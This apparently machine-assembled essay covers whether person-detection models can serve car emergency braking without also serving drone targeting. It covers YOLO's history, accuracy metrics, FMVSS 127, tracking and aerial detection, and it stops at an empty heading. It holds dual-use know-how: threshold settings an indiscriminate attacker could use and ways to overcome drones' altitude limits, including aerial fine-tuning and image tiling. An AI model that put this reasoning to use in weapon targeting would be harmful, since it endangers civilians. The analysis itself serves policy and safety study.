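# Human Detection Models and Dual Use: Can Safety Be Separated from Targeting?

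## Recognising people and the question of dual use

Human detection models are computer programs that find people in images. Carmakers build them into systems that brake when somebody steps into the road, and rescue teams run them on drone footage to look for missing walkers. Police forces and armies have uses for them too. Developers train the models on large collections of pictures in which annotators have marked every person. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has the file can copy and run.

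A camera image shows two people on a street, one on the pavement and one stepping off the kerb. Software in a car and software on an armed drone can each find both people and draw a box around each. Up to this point the two systems may have done identical work, possibly with the same weights. The car then uses the boxes to calculate that one person is in the way and brakes, while the drone uses them to fly at one of the people. The dispute over these models is whether anyone can supply the car's ability without also supplying the drone's.

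### Four capabilities

"Recognising people" covers four separate abilities, and they do not raise the same worries.

Person detection means finding every person in an image and marking where each one is, usually with a rectangle called a bounding box. Joseph Redmon's doctoral dissertation, *Practical Computer Vision* (2021), describes object detection as identifying what is in an image and where; person detection is object detection applied to people. The result is anonymous. The detector labels both a commuter and a soldier "person", and it does not link the boxes in one frame to those in the next.

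Tracking links detections from frame to frame so that each person keeps one label. A computer can then calculate the person's speed and direction from the linked positions. A car needs this to estimate whether a pedestrian on the kerb will be in its lane a second from now, and a drone needs it to keep following one person among several.

Pose estimation adds information about what a person is doing by locating joints such as elbows and knees. It can show that a cyclist has raised an arm to turn, that a hiker is lying still, or that a soldier has put both hands up. It also helps to tell people apart in a crowd. In *NATO designs a cyber-defense AI*, a 2018 issue of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark described a method from Tsinghua University, Tencent AI Lab and Cardiff University that separates overlapping people by their poses. Clark discussed it as a step forward for surveillance systems.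 The same problem arises when a car has to detect people who partly hide one another in a busy street.

Re-identification means recognising a person seen earlier or by another camera, usually without knowing their name. If someone walks behind a bus, re-identification can give them the same label again when they reappear. Used across a city's cameras, it can record where a person went all day. It contributes least to braking, since a car has to stop for a stranger as readily as for someone it passed a minute ago.

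As models move from detecting a person to identifying a particular one, the safety case for them generally weakens and they become more useful to someone hunting an individual. However, an attacker who does not care whom he hits may need little more than detection, which automatic braking also requires.

The four are also less distinct in software than in their definitions. In his dissertation, Redmon describes work on a detector that would output an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar things close together) instead of a fixed category. He wanted users to be able to add new kinds of object without retraining the model. This would help people who count fish or find door handles, but Redmon adds that it would also allow tracking and re-identification.

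### What "dual use" means

"Dual use" has two senses. In export control, it refers to things with both a civilian and a military use. The legal scholar Machiko Kanetake explains in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* that the law needs this restriction because almost anything can serve two purposes. A golf club, for example, can be used as sports equipment or as a bludgeon. In research ethics, the term is broader. In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, the philosopher John Forge (2009) describes the general idea as a technology with an intended use that is good, or at least not bad, and a second, bad use that its developers did not intend.

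These senses overlap but are not the same. If a city uses re-identification to follow protesters from camera to camera, the use is harmful but not military. Armies can also use person detectors to find their own wounded, which few people would call harmful. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, adopt the broad sense but say that military use is not the same as misuse. One of their examples is Betaflight, free flight-control software that Ukrainian drone makers widely use in attack drones. Forge counts all weapons innovation as bad, including work for the defence of friendly states, though he acknowledges that he assumes this rather than argues for it. Someone who thinks Ukraine's defence is just will not classify these drones as he does. Under the first sense, people can agree that a use is military even if they disagree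 about whether it is bad.

The term "dual use" comes from Cold War trade policy. Righetti and Boulanin credit the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, with coining it in the 1990s, but the OTA was already using it in *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979). That report's chapter *Multilateral Export Control Policy* deals with CoCom, the informal committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries. CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. The industrial list held the "dual-use items", nominally civilian products with military potential, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Few members disputed the restrictions on munitions and nuclear material. Most of the committee's work arose from the industrial list, so the hard cases were ordinary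 useful goods from the beginning. Person detection would belong on that list with the computers.

Neither sense helps much if it covers everything someone could conceivably misuse. Forge therefore proposes a test of likelihood. An item is dual-use if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that it can help someone design or produce a weapon or a great enough threat that it can go into an improvised one. He notes that scissors become dual-use at an airport's security screen and stop being dual-use at the exit from baggage claim. Person detection seems to meet this definition. Righetti and Boulanin find it easy to foresee that open software for vision-based navigation could be used for drone surveillance and strikes, and software that finds people is at least as close to those uses.

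However, Forge also holds that classifying things as dual-use is pointless when they are so common that nobody can control their supply. He contrasts objects with knowledge, because a government that fails to stop one shipment of fertiliser can still stop the next, but it cannot take back knowledge of how to make a weapon once that knowledge has spread. A file of weights fits neither description well. It is a product, like fertiliser, but people can copy it with almost no effort, like knowledge.

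*The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009), a UK Parliament briefing note on the misuse of science, defines a dilemma as a situation in which the same scientific work can do good or be misused, and it is unclear how to prevent the misuse without giving up the benefits. A capability is separable if this problem can be solved, meaning that someone can supply the safety use without also supplying the targeting use.

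Targeting means selecting a person for attack, but people also use the word more widely, for singling a person out for surveillance. The two require different capabilities. An attack may be over in seconds and need not involve knowing who the victim is. Surveillance becomes more powerful the longer it continues, so an operator wants to find the same person again the next day, on a different camera, and perhaps to do this for thousands of people at once. A safeguard against one can therefore be useless against the other. Removing all re-identification ability from a model would greatly hinder a stalker or a secret police force, but it would have almost no effect on a drone that attacks whoever is in front of it.

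### Three levels at which separation could succeed

A laboratory that wants to support cars that brake for people, but not drones that target them, could try to separate the two uses in the model, the system around it, or the rules about its use.

Separation in the model would mean weights that work for safety but not for targeting. For example, they might detect pedestrians from the height of a car's windscreen but miss them from the air. This would be the most valuable kind of separation, because anyone who downloaded the weights would get only the safety use, at least until they trained them further.

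The system is whatever a builder attaches to the model. In a car, the detector sits between a camera and a brake controller. A weapon also needs a detector, along with some means of choosing a person, moving towards them and harming them. A manufacturer can seal the detector inside the product, so that the customer gets the braking but has no access to the detector's bounding boxes. This safeguard works as long as nobody can extract the model or find an equally good one elsewhere.

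Licences, terms of use, export permits and the law of war set out who may use a capability and for what purpose. These rules do not change the capability itself, so they restrain only people who are willing to obey them or whom a court or ministry can reach.

The measures that Righetti and Boulanin collect from other fields mostly fit this scheme. Releasing a version with reduced functions acts on the model. Geofencing (software that disables a machine outside a permitted area), monitoring and protection against tampering act on the system. Licences that prohibit certain uses are rules, and so is controlled access, where the developer gives the work only to trusted researchers or organisations that accept its terms. In person detection, these measures depend on one another more than Righetti and Boulanin's list of options for researchers suggests, though such a list is reasonable for robotics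 as a whole. If nobody can split the weights, the safeguards have to be in the system. If the weights are also on a public website, whoever downloads them builds the system, so only the rules are left.

### Redmon and YOLO

The question of dual use became widely known through YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a detector by Joseph Redmon and colleagues whose main attraction was speed. Redmon recalls that when he started working on detection, the best programs took more than 20 seconds per image on a $3,000 graphics card, which is too slow for braking a car or pursuing a person. YOLO cut that to about 20 milliseconds. Redmon put the code online, free for any use, and a newcomer could get it running with five commands. Other researchers used it in medicine, underwater robotics, ecology and aids for blind people.

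The detector had military funding from the start. *You Only Look Once* (2015), the paper that introduced it, acknowledges partial support from the US Office of Naval Research, alongside the National Science Foundation and a private award. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) presented the third version in *YOLOv3*, a jokey technical report whose last section is about what people will do with detectors. They write that many of the researchers work at Google and Facebook, and remark with heavy sarcasm that the technology will surely not be used to harvest and sell personal data. They describe the military as the other big funder of vision research and are just as sarcastic about it killing people with new technology. In a footnote, they disclose that "the author" has funding from the Office of Naval Research and Google.

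Despite their jokes, Redmon and Farhadi argue that researchers have a duty to at least consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it. "We owe the world that much," they write. They hope that most people using computer vision are counting zebras in a national park or following their cat around the house, but they say it is already being put to questionable use. Clark quoted their sarcastic lines about Google, Facebook and the military that same month. He noted that YOLO gives hobbyists nearly the best detection available on tiny computers, and that something so broadly useful will also be useful to bad actors.

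In February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* describes the exchange that led to it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had just asked authors to add a statement on the wider consequences of their work. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suggested that writing one might lead some authors to reconsider submitting. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto asked for an example of a paper that someone should hold back for such reasons. Redmon offered himself as an example, writing that he had loved the work but that its military applications and the threat to privacy "became impossible to ignore".

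Several researchers disagreed, for different reasons. Grosse argued that predicting the social effects of AI is difficult and takes expertise, so specialists and organisations should do it instead of each paper's authors. Redmon called that a really bad argument, since it excuses researchers from thinking about consequences just because it is hard. Redmon's argument is more convincing in his own case, because it took no special expertise to foresee that a fast, free person detector would interest armies, and the Navy was already paying for some of the work. Grosse's argument applies better to abstract research whose uses nobody can yet guess.

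Kevin Zakka, then a master's student at Stanford, objected that Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported a similar reaction, that the field would benefit from a scientist with an ethical compass and that his departure would not hold the research back. Others proposed that he work only on something like medical imaging. Separating work by subject matter in this way might have kept his future research away from weapons, but it would not have affected the general-purpose detector already in circulation, since medical researchers were running the same code as everyone else.

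The prediction that research would continue proved right within about two months. *YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020), released on 22 April 2020, improved on the third version's accuracy by 10% and its speed by 12%. Developers could train it on a single ordinary graphics card, and the paper's introduction mentions car collision warning as one use for better real-time detectors. Other teams continued using the name, and the numbering had reached YOLOv10 by July 2024, according to the references in *Surveying You Only Look Once (YOLO) Multispectral Object Detection Advancements* (2024).

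Redmon's departure is weak evidence that restraint is futile, because he left after publishing everything. Other people had the code, the weights and the method, and the field was large and well funded, so the supply of detectors hardly depended on him any more. Speaking of facial recognition, he said that nobody would develop it if enough researchers thought about the risks, and one resignation does not test that claim. His leaving also did not change the model, the systems or the rules. The weights he had released still found people as well as before, anyone could still attach them to anything, and his permission for any use still stood.

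## How a detector finds people, and what braking and attacking ask of it

The weights that Redmon left online turn a picture into a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. The builder of a car or drone must decide how high that score has to be before the machine acts, and much of the difference between braking and attacking is in where the builder sets that threshold.

### From pixels to boxes

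A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. The first version of YOLO, as Redmon describes it, resizes the photograph to 448 by 448 pixels, which leaves about 600,000 numbers. It passes these through a neural network once to predict boxes around objects, then discards the boxes with low confidence.

Most of the network consists of convolutional layers, each of which slides a set of small filters across the image. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the results. The sum is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output, so its filters can respond to combinations of edges. After many layers, some filters respond to shapes such as heads and legs. Engineers call the filters' outputs features.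 They train the filters rather than designing them by hand. During training, a computer compares the network's boxes with those that annotators drew, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many thousands of pictures.

The detector then turns the features into candidate boxes. Older detectors cut the picture into many windows and ran a classifier on each, which made them slow. YOLO instead divides the picture into a grid of S by S cells. Each cell predicts B boxes, and each box takes five numbers: two for its centre, two for its width and height, and one for the confidence that it fits an object. The cell also predicts a probability for each of C classes, such as "person", "dog" or "car". The output is therefore S × S × (5B + C) numbers. The first version used a grid of 7 by 7, two boxes per cell and 20 classes, which gives 1,470 numbers describing 98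 boxes.

To score a box as a person, the software multiplies the box's confidence by the probability of the class "person". A box with a confidence of 0.8 and a person probability of 0.9 scores 0.72. Most of the 98 boxes score close to zero. The model can also assign the wrong class, as in one of Redmon's sample pictures, where it labels a person as an aeroplane.

A detector often draws several boxes around the same person. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, in which the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. This occasionally deletes the box around a real person who is standing close behind another. Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, are trained to output one box per object, so they skip this step.

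No step from pixels to boxes depends on why somebody wants the boxes.

### Measuring accuracy

To test a detector, researchers need a rule for when a box counts as correct. They use intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area of overlap between the two boxes ÷ total area the two boxes cover

Suppose an annotator has drawn a box 50 pixels wide and 100 high around a pedestrian, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 40 × 100 = 4,000 pixels. The two boxes together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. In many benchmarks, a box counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one would pass, though it would fail a stricter test at 0.75.

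Average precision (AP) builds on this rule. For example, a street scene has four people, and the detector returns six boxes, sorted here by confidence. At each box in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the four people found so far.

| Confidence | What the box surrounds | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Woman on the crossing | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 |
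| 0.90 | Man on the pavement | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | Mannequin in a shop window | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | Man partly behind a bus shelter | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | Loose second box around the woman | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 |
| 0.04 | Child half hidden by a parked car | Yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 |

AP is the average of the precision values at the rows where the detector finds a new person: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) ÷ 4 = 0.85. If the detector had missed the child, the last value would be zero and AP would fall to 0.69. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they calculate the average, and many also average over several IoU limits.

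A builder who acts only on boxes scoring above 0.5 gets three of the four people and one mannequin. With the same model, and therefore the same AP, a builder who acts on every box above 0.01 gets all four people and two false boxes.

AP also depends only on the order of the boxes. If the child's box had a confidence of 0.29 instead of 0.04, AP would not change, but the difference would matter a great deal to a builder choosing a threshold. Redmon mocks this weakness with a picture of two imaginary detectors that both get a perfect score, captioned "Totally equal". A high AP therefore shows that a detector ranks people above lamp posts, but not what a confidence of 0.04 means. To give it a meaning, developers have to calibrate the scores so that about four in every hundred boxes scored at 0.04 contain a person. They can check this on pictures kept out of training and correct the scores if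 necessary.

### Detectors that take a word as input

The detectors described so far have a fixed list of classes. Redmon notes that the standard detection datasets had 20 or 80 classes, and that adding another meant labelling hundreds or thousands of images and training again. His second version, YOLO9000, still had a fixed list, but extended it to more than 9,000 classes by combining detection data with a much larger collection of pictures that had labels but no boxes.

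An open-vocabulary detector replaces the list with text. The user types "person", and the model's text encoder turns the word into an embedding. Another part of the model produces an embedding for each candidate box in the image. The box's class score is how close its embedding lies to the word's. This works because developers train the two parts together on many captioned images, adjusting the weights so that matching pictures and phrases end up close together and mismatched ones far apart. The later steps, thresholding and usually the removal of duplicates, are the same as before.

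Open-vocabulary detectors remove one option for separating safety from targeting. Developers of a fixed-list detector could, at least in theory, leave out the "person" class and publish a detector of cars, dogs and traffic lights. An open-vocabulary detector has no such entry to delete, and a user who cannot search for "person" can try "pedestrian" or "hiker". Users can also search for narrower categories, such as "person lying down" or "soldier". But the score for "soldier" measures how closely someone resembles the people whom captions describe as soldiers, so a hunter in camouflage may score well.

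### What the American braking rule requires

The best-documented safety use of person detection is automatic emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, reports in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that motor vehicle crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians in the United States in 2019, up from 4,302 in 2010. The toll has since passed 7,000 a year, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

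NHTSA's document set out a new standard, FMVSS 127, for cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. They must warn the driver and brake automatically when they are about to hit a pedestrian, at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. The official text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets track tests with mannequins, and a car passes a test only if it does not touch the mannequin.

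| Mannequin | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at walking pace | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child walking out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

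In the dark tests, the only significant light comes from the car's headlamps, and testers run the tests once with low beams and once with high beams. The standard also limits false braking. At 80 km/h, the car must not brake sharply for a steel plate lying on the road or when it drives between two parked cars. All tests take place on a dry track without rain or fog.

The standard does not require the car to recognise the mannequin as a person, but a car that braked only for solid objects already in its path would brake too late to stop in the crossing test. A car travelling at 60 km/h that can brake at 0.9 g has to start about one second before impact. At that moment, a mannequin walking at 5 km/h is still about 1.3 metres from the middle of the car's path, just outside the width of a typical car. The car therefore has to predict that the mannequin will keep walking. It could make such predictions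 for every moving object, but it would also have to brake for people who are standing still and ignore steel plates. Knowing which objects are people helps with both.

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. These figures include people in cars hit from behind. Most vehicles would need only better software, and about 5% would need an additional radar sensor. The agency put the cost at $354 million a year, or at most $680,000 for each life saved or equivalent reduction in injuries. The US government values a statistical life at $11.6 million for such calculations.

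The standard is not yet in force for new cars. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and that the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031. Its press release is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days. NHTSA wants the delay because it says 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024 the agency had called the technology mature enough to mandate, though it already allowed manufacturers five years to improve it. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic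 Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road safety group that calls the delay unnecessary.

Automakers have fitted emergency braking without waiting for the rule. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles. The pledge concerned collisions with other vehicles, but IIHS says today's systems can typically detect pedestrians too.

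### How well pedestrian braking works

Estimates of the benefit vary by a factor of about four. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (Cicchino, 2022) is probably the most careful published comparison. It used models on which pedestrian braking was an optional extra, so it could compare otherwise identical cars with and without the system. The study covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, and found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes for cars with the system. Buyers who pay for safety equipment may also drive more carefully, which could inflate this figure, so Cicchino ran a second analysis that compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash the system cannot affect.

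IIHS (2022) listed other estimates in a petition. Insurance data showed 35% fewer pedestrian-related claims. Separate studies of General Motors and Toyota vehicles found reductions of 14% and 16%, but neither was statistically significant.

The lowest figure comes from the largest study. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, matched equipment records with police reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. According to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, the study found a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. This group includes cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. If the systems recognise them less reliably than people on foot, the reduction for pedestrians is larger than 9%. A reduction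 of between 9% and 27% seems a reasonable reading of these studies, though where it falls in that range is uncertain.

The effect on deaths is probably smaller, because 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur in the dark and Cicchino found no benefit at night on unlit roads. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (2024), an IIHS analysis of 5,894 test runs with 212 vehicles, found that the systems responded later and slowed the car less at night on low beam than by day.

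Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested how clothing and street lighting affect automatic braking for pedestrians. They drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crossing at night, and the cars hit it in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. When the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which help human drivers to recognise a walking figure, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all. Both slowed for the same mannequin in plain black clothing under at least some of the lighting conditions. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the body up into segments, so that the systems no longer detected a complete human form. This would fit the way a detector builds up a person from smaller features. Road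 workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, though on brighter clothing that the study did not test.

The motoring organisation AAA (2025) found a similar weakness, although the cars it tested avoided 60% of night-time collisions, compared with none in 2019. High-visibility clothing caused no trouble by day, when the cars avoided the mannequin 95% of the time, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. AAA tested only four cars, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*, so the percentages are rough.

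The tests have a gap in how they cover children. A child half an adult's height fills about a quarter as many pixels at the same distance and is more easily hidden behind a parked car. FMVSS 127 uses the child mannequin only in daylight, so a car could meet the standard without anyone having checked whether it brakes for a child at night.

### When a car should brake

A car's software can err by braking when the car would not have hit anyone, with loss C_false, or by failing to brake when the car will hit someone, with loss C_miss. Let p be the calibrated probability that a person is there and that the car will hit them unless it brakes. Assume that correct decisions have zero loss.

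If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The car should brake even if it is 99.8% likely that nobody is in danger. In the street scene above, it should respond to the child detected at 0.04 if she is about to step out. A threshold of 0.5 would have discarded her box.

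The ratio of 1,000 is an illustration, but NHTSA's figures allow a rough check. In 2019 crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians and injured about 76,000, so about 8% of these casualties were deaths. At $11.6 million per death, the expected loss from hitting a pedestrian is roughly $880,000, not counting injuries. The ratio of 1,000 would put the cost of a needless stop at about $880. That seems too high for a brief scare on an empty road and too low for a stop that causes a pile-up on a busy one, so the right threshold depends on the traffic behind the car.

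In practice, manufacturers have reasons to set the threshold higher. A car that brakes whenever p is just above 0.001 makes nearly a thousand needless stops for every collision it prevents, and few drivers would tolerate that. The formula weighs each stop separately and doesn't account for drivers losing trust in the system. Carmakers raised this kind of objection to FMVSS 127. Harris and colleagues report that the head of their association said the rule would endlessly "frustrate drivers", and NHTSA is now asking the public for data on false braking. Better detectors ease the conflict by giving real people higher scores and shop-window mannequins lower ones, but manufacturers still have to choose a threshold.

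### When an attacker would strike

The same reasoning applies to a weapon, but the mistakes are weighted differently. For an attacker who obeys the laws of war, attacking someone he may not attack is a worse mistake than letting a lawful target go. If he regards it as 1,000 times as bad, he should attack only when the probability that the target is lawful exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

This probability refers to something else, however. The car needs to know whether a person is there. The attacker needs to know whether the person is a lawful target, and that probability, q, is the product of two others:

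q = P(a person is there) × P(lawful target, given that a person is there).

A person detector supplies only the first factor. Suppose 100 people are in a market and the law permits an attacker to target five of them, who are fighters. A perfect detector finds all 100 with a confidence of 1.0, but q, the probability that a given person is a lawful target, is still only 0.05. At a ratio of 1,000, the attacker would need 0.999. That ratio may be too high, since an enemy who gets away may kill the attacker's own soldiers, but even if he weighed the two mistakes equally, he would need more than 0.5, ten times the probability he has from the detector.

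Better person detection cannot close this gap, because the second factor depends on facts that a picture may not contain. Combatants are generally lawful targets, but not once they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Army medics are protected even though they wear uniforms. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a farmer with a rifle may be guarding sheep. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. The treaty does not give a percentage for "doubt", so the figure of 0.999 only stands in for a strict standard. An open-vocabulary detector that searches for "soldier" gives some evidence about the second factor, but only from appearance.

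An attacker who does not care which people he hits can ignore the second factor. He only needs to avoid wasting a weapon on something that is not a person, such as a tree or an empty coat. If he minds that about as much as missing a victim, his threshold is 0.5, and he can compare it with the number that a person detector already produces. The detector therefore gives him all the recognition he needs.

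A bare person detector is therefore more useful to an indiscriminate attacker than to one who respects the law. But a lawful attacker can get the second factor from another source. If his side has good reason to believe that only enemy troops remain in a stretch of trenches, nearly everyone the detector finds there may be a lawful target, and q comes close to p. A human operator can also watch the video and decide about each person while the detector does the searching. In both cases the detector is useful to him, but the judgement about lawfulness comes from intelligence or from the operator, and it can be wrong even when every box contains a person.

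An indiscriminate attacker can therefore use the same weights file as the car's builder. They use the scores differently only in the threshold they set, which is 0.001 for the car and 0.5 for the weapon. Anyone who has the weights can change the threshold, because it is a setting in the surrounding software. Publishing a detector with its threshold fixed at 0.001 would not hinder the attacker, since each box still comes with its score and he can ignore the low ones. Using the same weights for both purposes assumes that the detector works as well from the air as it does through a windscreen.

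Releasing a deliberately mediocre detector would not help either, because lowering accuracy would ruin the safety use well before it ruined an attacker's. A car has to find nearly every person in its path, including a child in the dark or a worker in reflective clothing, because each miss may kill someone. An attacker who will accept any victim can miss several people and wait for the next one. A detector that missed four in ten people at night would be a poor basis for automatic braking, but the attacker could still use it.

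## Following people and finding them from the air

A detector processes each video frame separately, so it can find the same pedestrian thirty times in a second without recording that the thirty boxes surround one person. Tracking links those boxes to the same person.

### The tracking loop

In most trackers, a detector draws a box around each person in each frame, and separate software links the boxes from frame to frame. The classic simple version is SORT (Simple Online and Realtime Tracking). *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) uses SORT as the starting point for comparing newer methods.

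SORT stores the position, size and speed of each person's box and predicts where the box will be in the next frame by assuming that the person keeps moving as before. It then measures the IoU between every predicted box and every newly detected one, and pairs them so that the total overlap is as large as possible. Since both the prediction and the detection contain errors, SORT updates each matched track to a box between the two.

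Suppose the software is following Anna, Ben and Carla, whose boxes are all 50 pixels wide, and the detector returns three new boxes.

| Predicted position | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SORT matches Anna with box 1 and Ben with box 2 because this gives the highest total overlap, 0.52 + 0.56 = 1.08. Anna's prediction overlaps most with box 2, but pairing them would leave Ben with box 1 and a total of only 0.61 + 0.09 = 0.70. Carla, who may have walked behind a tree, has no match. Box 3 could be a newcomer or a false detection. As *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) explains, SORT starts a proper track for such a box only if the detector finds it again over the next few frames, three by default.

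In this example, both matched boxes lie about 15 pixels to the left of their predictions, as they would if the camera had turned slightly to the right. If it had turned twice as far, Ben's box would lie almost exactly at Anna's predicted position, and matching by the largest total overlap would assign his box to her. Trackers for moving cameras therefore estimate how far the background has shifted and move the predictions by the same amount before matching. With that correction, both overlaps in the example rise to 0.96. This step matters more for a drone's camera than for one on a wall, because the drone's camera moves nearly all the time.

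With its default settings, SORT drops Carla as soon as one frame passes without a match. Other trackers keep predicting her position for a set number of frames. If she walks at 1.4 metres per second and the tree hides her for two seconds, she should reappear about three metres further on. If she turns back, the prediction fails and she gets a new label. Some trackers also compare people's appearance, a form of re-identification, to bridge longer gaps.

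### What the tracking scores measure

Suppose a video shows two people for 100 frames each. The detector finds both in every frame, but the tracker swaps their labels halfway through. This result gets very different scores on three common metrics.

MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy) adds up missed people, false boxes and label changes, divides by the number of true boxes, and subtracts the result from 1. Here that is 1 − 2/200 = 0.99. IDF1 measures how many boxes carry the right label over the whole video, and gives 0.5. HOTA (higher-order tracking accuracy) combines a detection score and an association score, which *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) writes as

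HOTA = √(DetA × AssA).

Detection is perfect, so DetA is 1. AssA compares the frames in which a person appears with the frames that carry a given label. The two sets share 50 frames out of 150 in total, so AssA is one third and HOTA is 0.58.

Yang and colleagues' first baseline shows the same gap in real video. On MOT17, which contains street and shopping-mall scenes, it scored 65 out of 100 for detection and 63 for association. On DanceTrack, where the dancers look alike and move unpredictably, detection rose to 80 and association fell to 36. It matters little if a car's software mixes up two pedestrians who are both in its way, but someone trying to follow one particular person loses them the first time the tracker swaps identities. Soldiers in uniform probably look more like the dancers than the shoppers.

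### How small a person looks from the air

An attacker can use an ordinary detector's weights on a drone only if the weights can also detect people from above. That depends largely on how many pixels a person fills in the image.

Take a 4K camera, whose image is 3,840 pixels wide, with a lens that covers an angle of 70 degrees. At a distance of 100 metres, the image spans

2 × 100 m × tan(35°) ≈ 140 m,

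which gives 3,840 ÷ 140 ≈ 27 pixels per metre. A person 1.7 metres tall, seen from the side, is about 47 pixels high. From directly overhead, a standing person is just a head and shoulders, about 14 pixels across. Many detectors shrink the image to 640 pixels wide before processing it, which turns the 47 pixels into 8 and the 14 into 2.

People this small are normal in drone footage. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026), which uses video from sea rescue exercises, gives the example of a person about 23 by 26 pixels in size in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. The steep angle also makes detection harder for a detector trained on upright figures with visible legs, because people don't look like that from overhead. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* that one leading detector is about half as accurate on drone images as on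 ordinary photographs.

In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) directly tested how a drone's height affects person detection. They filmed a walker with the drone's camera pointing down and counted how often a small YOLO model's 16 highest-scoring detections included the walker. They tested two versions of the model. One used general-purpose weights trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They trained the other on HERIDAL, a set of aerial photographs for mountain rescue. The table gives each version's best result at each height.

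| Height | General-purpose weights | Trained on aerial rescue photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 117 m | 16% | 92% |
| 89 m | 13% | 88% |
| 60 m | 18% | 54% |
| 9 m | 89% | 69% |

The test was small, with one walker, dressed in red on pale gravel, and only eight frames at 89 metres. Image size mattered as much as training. At 117 metres, the rescue-trained model detected the walker in under 2% of frames when it processed the whole image at 640 pixels wide, and in 92% when the software cut the image into 24 full-resolution tiles, which took 24 times as much computation.

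The general-purpose weights find people at close range and mostly miss them from high up, so they come close to a separation that a laboratory might want to build on purpose. The barrier is weak, because fewer than 1,600 public photographs were enough to remove it and a drone can also avoid it by flying lower.

### Leaves, darkness and heat

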